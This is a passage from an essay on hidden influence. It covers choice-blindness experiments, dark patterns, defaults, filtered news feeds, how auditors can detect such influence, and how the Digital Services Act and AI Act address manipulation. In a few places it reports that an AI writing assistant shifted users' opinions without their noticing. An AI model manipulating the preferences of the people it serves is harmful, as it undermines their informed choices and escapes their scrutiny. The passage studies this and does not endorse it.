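The last row probably exaggerates the effect. Participants were less confident about the answers they let pass than about the ones they corrected, and weakly held opinions might have drifted anyway. Comparing all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones avoids this problem. On a 100-point scale, altering an answer moved people's ratings about 13 points towards the false answer within minutes, and the shift was about 5 points a week later. The immediate shift was larger when people had to give reasons for the answers they accepted, so giving reasons seems to have helped persuade them. A second experiment with 232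 people had similar results.

These participants became harder to predict. A forecaster who assumed that people would stay on their original side a week later would have been right for 88 percent of the unaltered answers, but only 59 percent of the false answers that people had accepted. Getting people to accept false answers would therefore not be enough for an influencer who wanted reliable supporters.

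The effect doesn't always appear or last. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) found that people's preference for a swapped option rose immediately after the swap, but according to Strandberg and colleagues this increase had disappeared a week later. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no change in voting intentions in Argentina. Participants in that study were less confident about altered answers even when they didn't report the alteration, which suggests they had some sense that something was wrong.

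A more serious objection is that people may notice a swap and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested this with 41 people who chose between pairs of colour photographs. The experimenters swapped eight of each person's choices, and participants reported 56 percent of these swaps at the time. The experimenters then explained the swaps and asked participants to pick out the swapped pictures. Including those identified later, participants spotted 92 percent. Their pupils also widened when they saw a wrong picture, even when they hadn't reported the swap. Ten people reported no swaps during the session, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

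The gap was smaller in a second experiment, in which 23 people chose between black-and-white photographs of faces. They reported 60 percent of the swaps at the time and 72 percent in total. Similar faces are presumably harder to tell apart and to remember afterwards. Whether people speak up also depends on whom they are dealing with. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues found in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025) that participants reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable. Users of a polished app may likewise assume an odd result is their own mistake.

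The number of complaints can therefore be much lower than the number of people who noticed. This may not explain the Swedish results, since someone who saw that an answer was false would seem to have little reason to agree with it a week later. But Strandberg and colleagues also mention a 1954 experiment in which people who argued for a view in a role-play moved towards it. People can apparently talk themselves into an opinion even when they know someone else assigned it to them.

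Choice blindness also suggests that changes in the outside world can be hard to notice. Someone who accepts the wrong photograph has failed to notice that they were given a different option from the one they chose, even though they are holding the photograph. The participants in Yang's experiment who sent a suspension letter while still wanting to cancel may have made the same mistake.

### Options nobody misses

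People often don't realise that someone has arranged their options. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning about Invisible Algorithms in News Feeds*, found that 25 of the 40 Facebook users they studied didn't know that an algorithm filtered their feed. The researchers then showed them the posts Facebook had left out. Some participants had noticed that certain friends never appeared, but had assumed that those friends had stopped posting or didn't want to share things with them.

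These users had seen the gap but misunderstood it, which is easy to do with a personalised menu. Customers in a shop that has run out of bread all see the same empty shelf and can talk about it. But if a service leaves documentaries off Ana's page and keeps them on Ben's, Ana has nothing to compare her page with unless she and Ben discuss it.

Manipulative on-screen designs can be just as hard to see. Di Geronimo, Braz and colleagues (2020), in *UI Dark Patterns and Where to Find Them*, examined 240 popular apps and found at least one dark pattern in 95 percent. They then showed recordings of apps to 589 people, and most failed to recognise the dark patterns, though people did better after learning what to look for. That improvement is more encouraging than the results with the writing assistant, but recognising a manipulative design in a recording is easier than resisting one while trying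 to get something done.

More forceful designs attract more attention. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Luguri and Strahilevitz offered Americans a dubious identity-protection service. Mild dark patterns more than doubled the share who signed up, and aggressive ones almost quadrupled it. The aggressive designs made many people angry, but the mild ones usually didn't. A company that wants to avoid complaints therefore has a reason to choose the mild version, even though fewer people will sign up.

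Knowing about a default often does little to weaken its effect. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, which records the medical treatment someone would want if they became too ill to decide. One option on the form was already selected. The researchers told some people about the default beforehand, and told others afterwards and let them change their answers. The default still influenced both groups.

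This is some evidence against Bovens's view that nudges typically work better when people don't notice them, at least for defaults. But the choices were hypothetical, and many people may not have had strong views about them. Someone who doesn't know which treatment they would want may keep the default because it is as good a guess as any, and learning about the default doesn't give them a better one. The students in Arad and Rubinstein's study, who did have opinions about saving, were more inclined to opt out when they knew the government had enrolled them.

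### When people find out

None of these studies compares the two routes directly. They use different tasks and different definitions of noticing, so we can't compare the three-quarters of participants who thought the writing assistant was balanced with the 25 of 40 who didn't know about Facebook's filter. A fair comparison would give some people fewer options and change the preferences of others until both groups were equally predictable, then ask everyone what had affected their choices. It would also need a control group that nobody had influenced, because some people will report an influence that never happened.

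The evidence supports part of the original argument. People usually notice open restrictions, such as a locked door or a price rise, and often miss changes in their own attitudes. But the evidence gives no good reason to think that they notice hidden options or quiet rearrangements more often than changes in what they want. In one way a hidden option is harder to detect than a changed preference, because Ana can't remember a film she never heard of, while Ben can remember that he used to watch documentaries.

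The difference is clearer once they find out. If a friend tells Ana about the documentary, she can watch it that evening, and she will still want to because her tastes haven't changed. Ben will probably go on liking crime films even if someone tells him why he likes them. He may be annoyed with the service, or decide that the films are good and that it did him a favour. The failed warnings about the writing assistant also suggest that finding out may not undo the change, although they were about opinions and were given within a single session.

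Defaults fall between these cases. An employee who learns about a pension default can opt out that day, but may keep the default through inertia. Telling people about a restriction therefore works best when ignorance was the only obstacle. If the obstacle is a long cancellation process, people learn who is responsible for it, but the process is still just as long.

### What outsiders can check

When the people affected don't notice an influence, someone else may have to look for it. Regulators, journalists and researchers can inspect an interface without knowing anything about its users' minds. They can count the screens a subscriber must go through to cancel, or check which boxes on a form are ticked by default.

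Personalised menus take more work to check, but outsiders can compare them. If a service hides documentaries from a random 30 percent of accounts, an auditor who opens ten accounts has a 97 percent chance of finding at least one without documentaries (1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97). If the service hides them only from people with a particular viewing history, an auditor using new accounts could miss the practice. The auditor would then have to build up similar histories or ask real users to share what they see.

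An auditor can't inspect Ben's tastes in this way. Seeing that he watches crime films four evenings out of five doesn't reveal what he would have watched without the promotions. The auditor needs a comparison group, and the smaller the change, the larger that group has to be. Suppose attitudes on a scale from 1 to 5 have a standard deviation of 1.2. With n people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

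1.2 × √(2/n)

With 100 people in each group, the standard error is 0.17 points, so a shift of 0.45 points, about the size that the writing assistant produced, is 2.65 standard errors and would be hard to mistake for chance. The auditor would need about 8,100 people in each group to detect a shift of 0.05 points as clearly. Shifts that small could still matter to a company with millions of users, which can run an experiment that large much more easily than an outsider can.

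Ana could prove her complaint with two screenshots. Ben would have trouble proving his even if it were true, because an experiment of any size shows only the average change. Models of how preferences shift, like the one Carroll and colleagues tested on simulated users, could estimate what he would have liked, but the estimate would depend on assumptions about how he makes choices.

### What European law prohibits

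Two European laws deal with manipulation, and the difference between them partly reflects this problem of proof. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The article lists three practices on which the European Commission may issue guidelines: making some choices more prominent than others, repeatedly asking users to reconsider a choice, and making it harder to leave a service than to join it. All three concern how a platform presents options, and an official can check for them by using the platform.

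The article doesn't apply to practices that EU consumer law or data protection law already covers. It applies only to online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store and publicly share information for their users. A social network is one, but a service like Netflix, which offers films it has licensed or made, probably isn't. Maya would have to rely on consumer law instead.

In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly for deceptive design. X sold blue checkmarks that labelled accounts as verified, without meaningfully checking who was behind the accounts. The Commission could establish the deception from the label and how X awarded it, without having to show that the checkmarks had changed what any user wanted.

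Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, comes closer to covering changes in preferences. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques whose objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. But the ban applies only if the technique leads someone to take a decision "that they would not have otherwise taken" and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

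Applying the Act therefore means working out what a person would have done without the influence, which is the question outsiders find hardest to answer. Its preamble recognises that people may know about a technique and still be unable to resist it, so a company couldn't necessarily defend itself by saying it had warned them. The Act also requires significant harm, which rules out many of the cases discussed here. Ben watches more crime films than he otherwise would, but this hardly harms him, and he can make an informed choice among the four films. A service could probably make him much more predictable without breaking this rule.

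Other parts of the Digital Services Act could help outsiders study such changes. The largest platforms must offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't use profiling, and must give approved researchers access to data for studying certain risks to society. Researchers can compare the two versions to see how profiling changes the options people are shown. To learn how it changes people's tastes, they would do better to ask for the results of experiments in which the platform decided at random who saw what. Comparing the users of each version isn't enough, because people who turn profiling off probably differed from the others to begin with.
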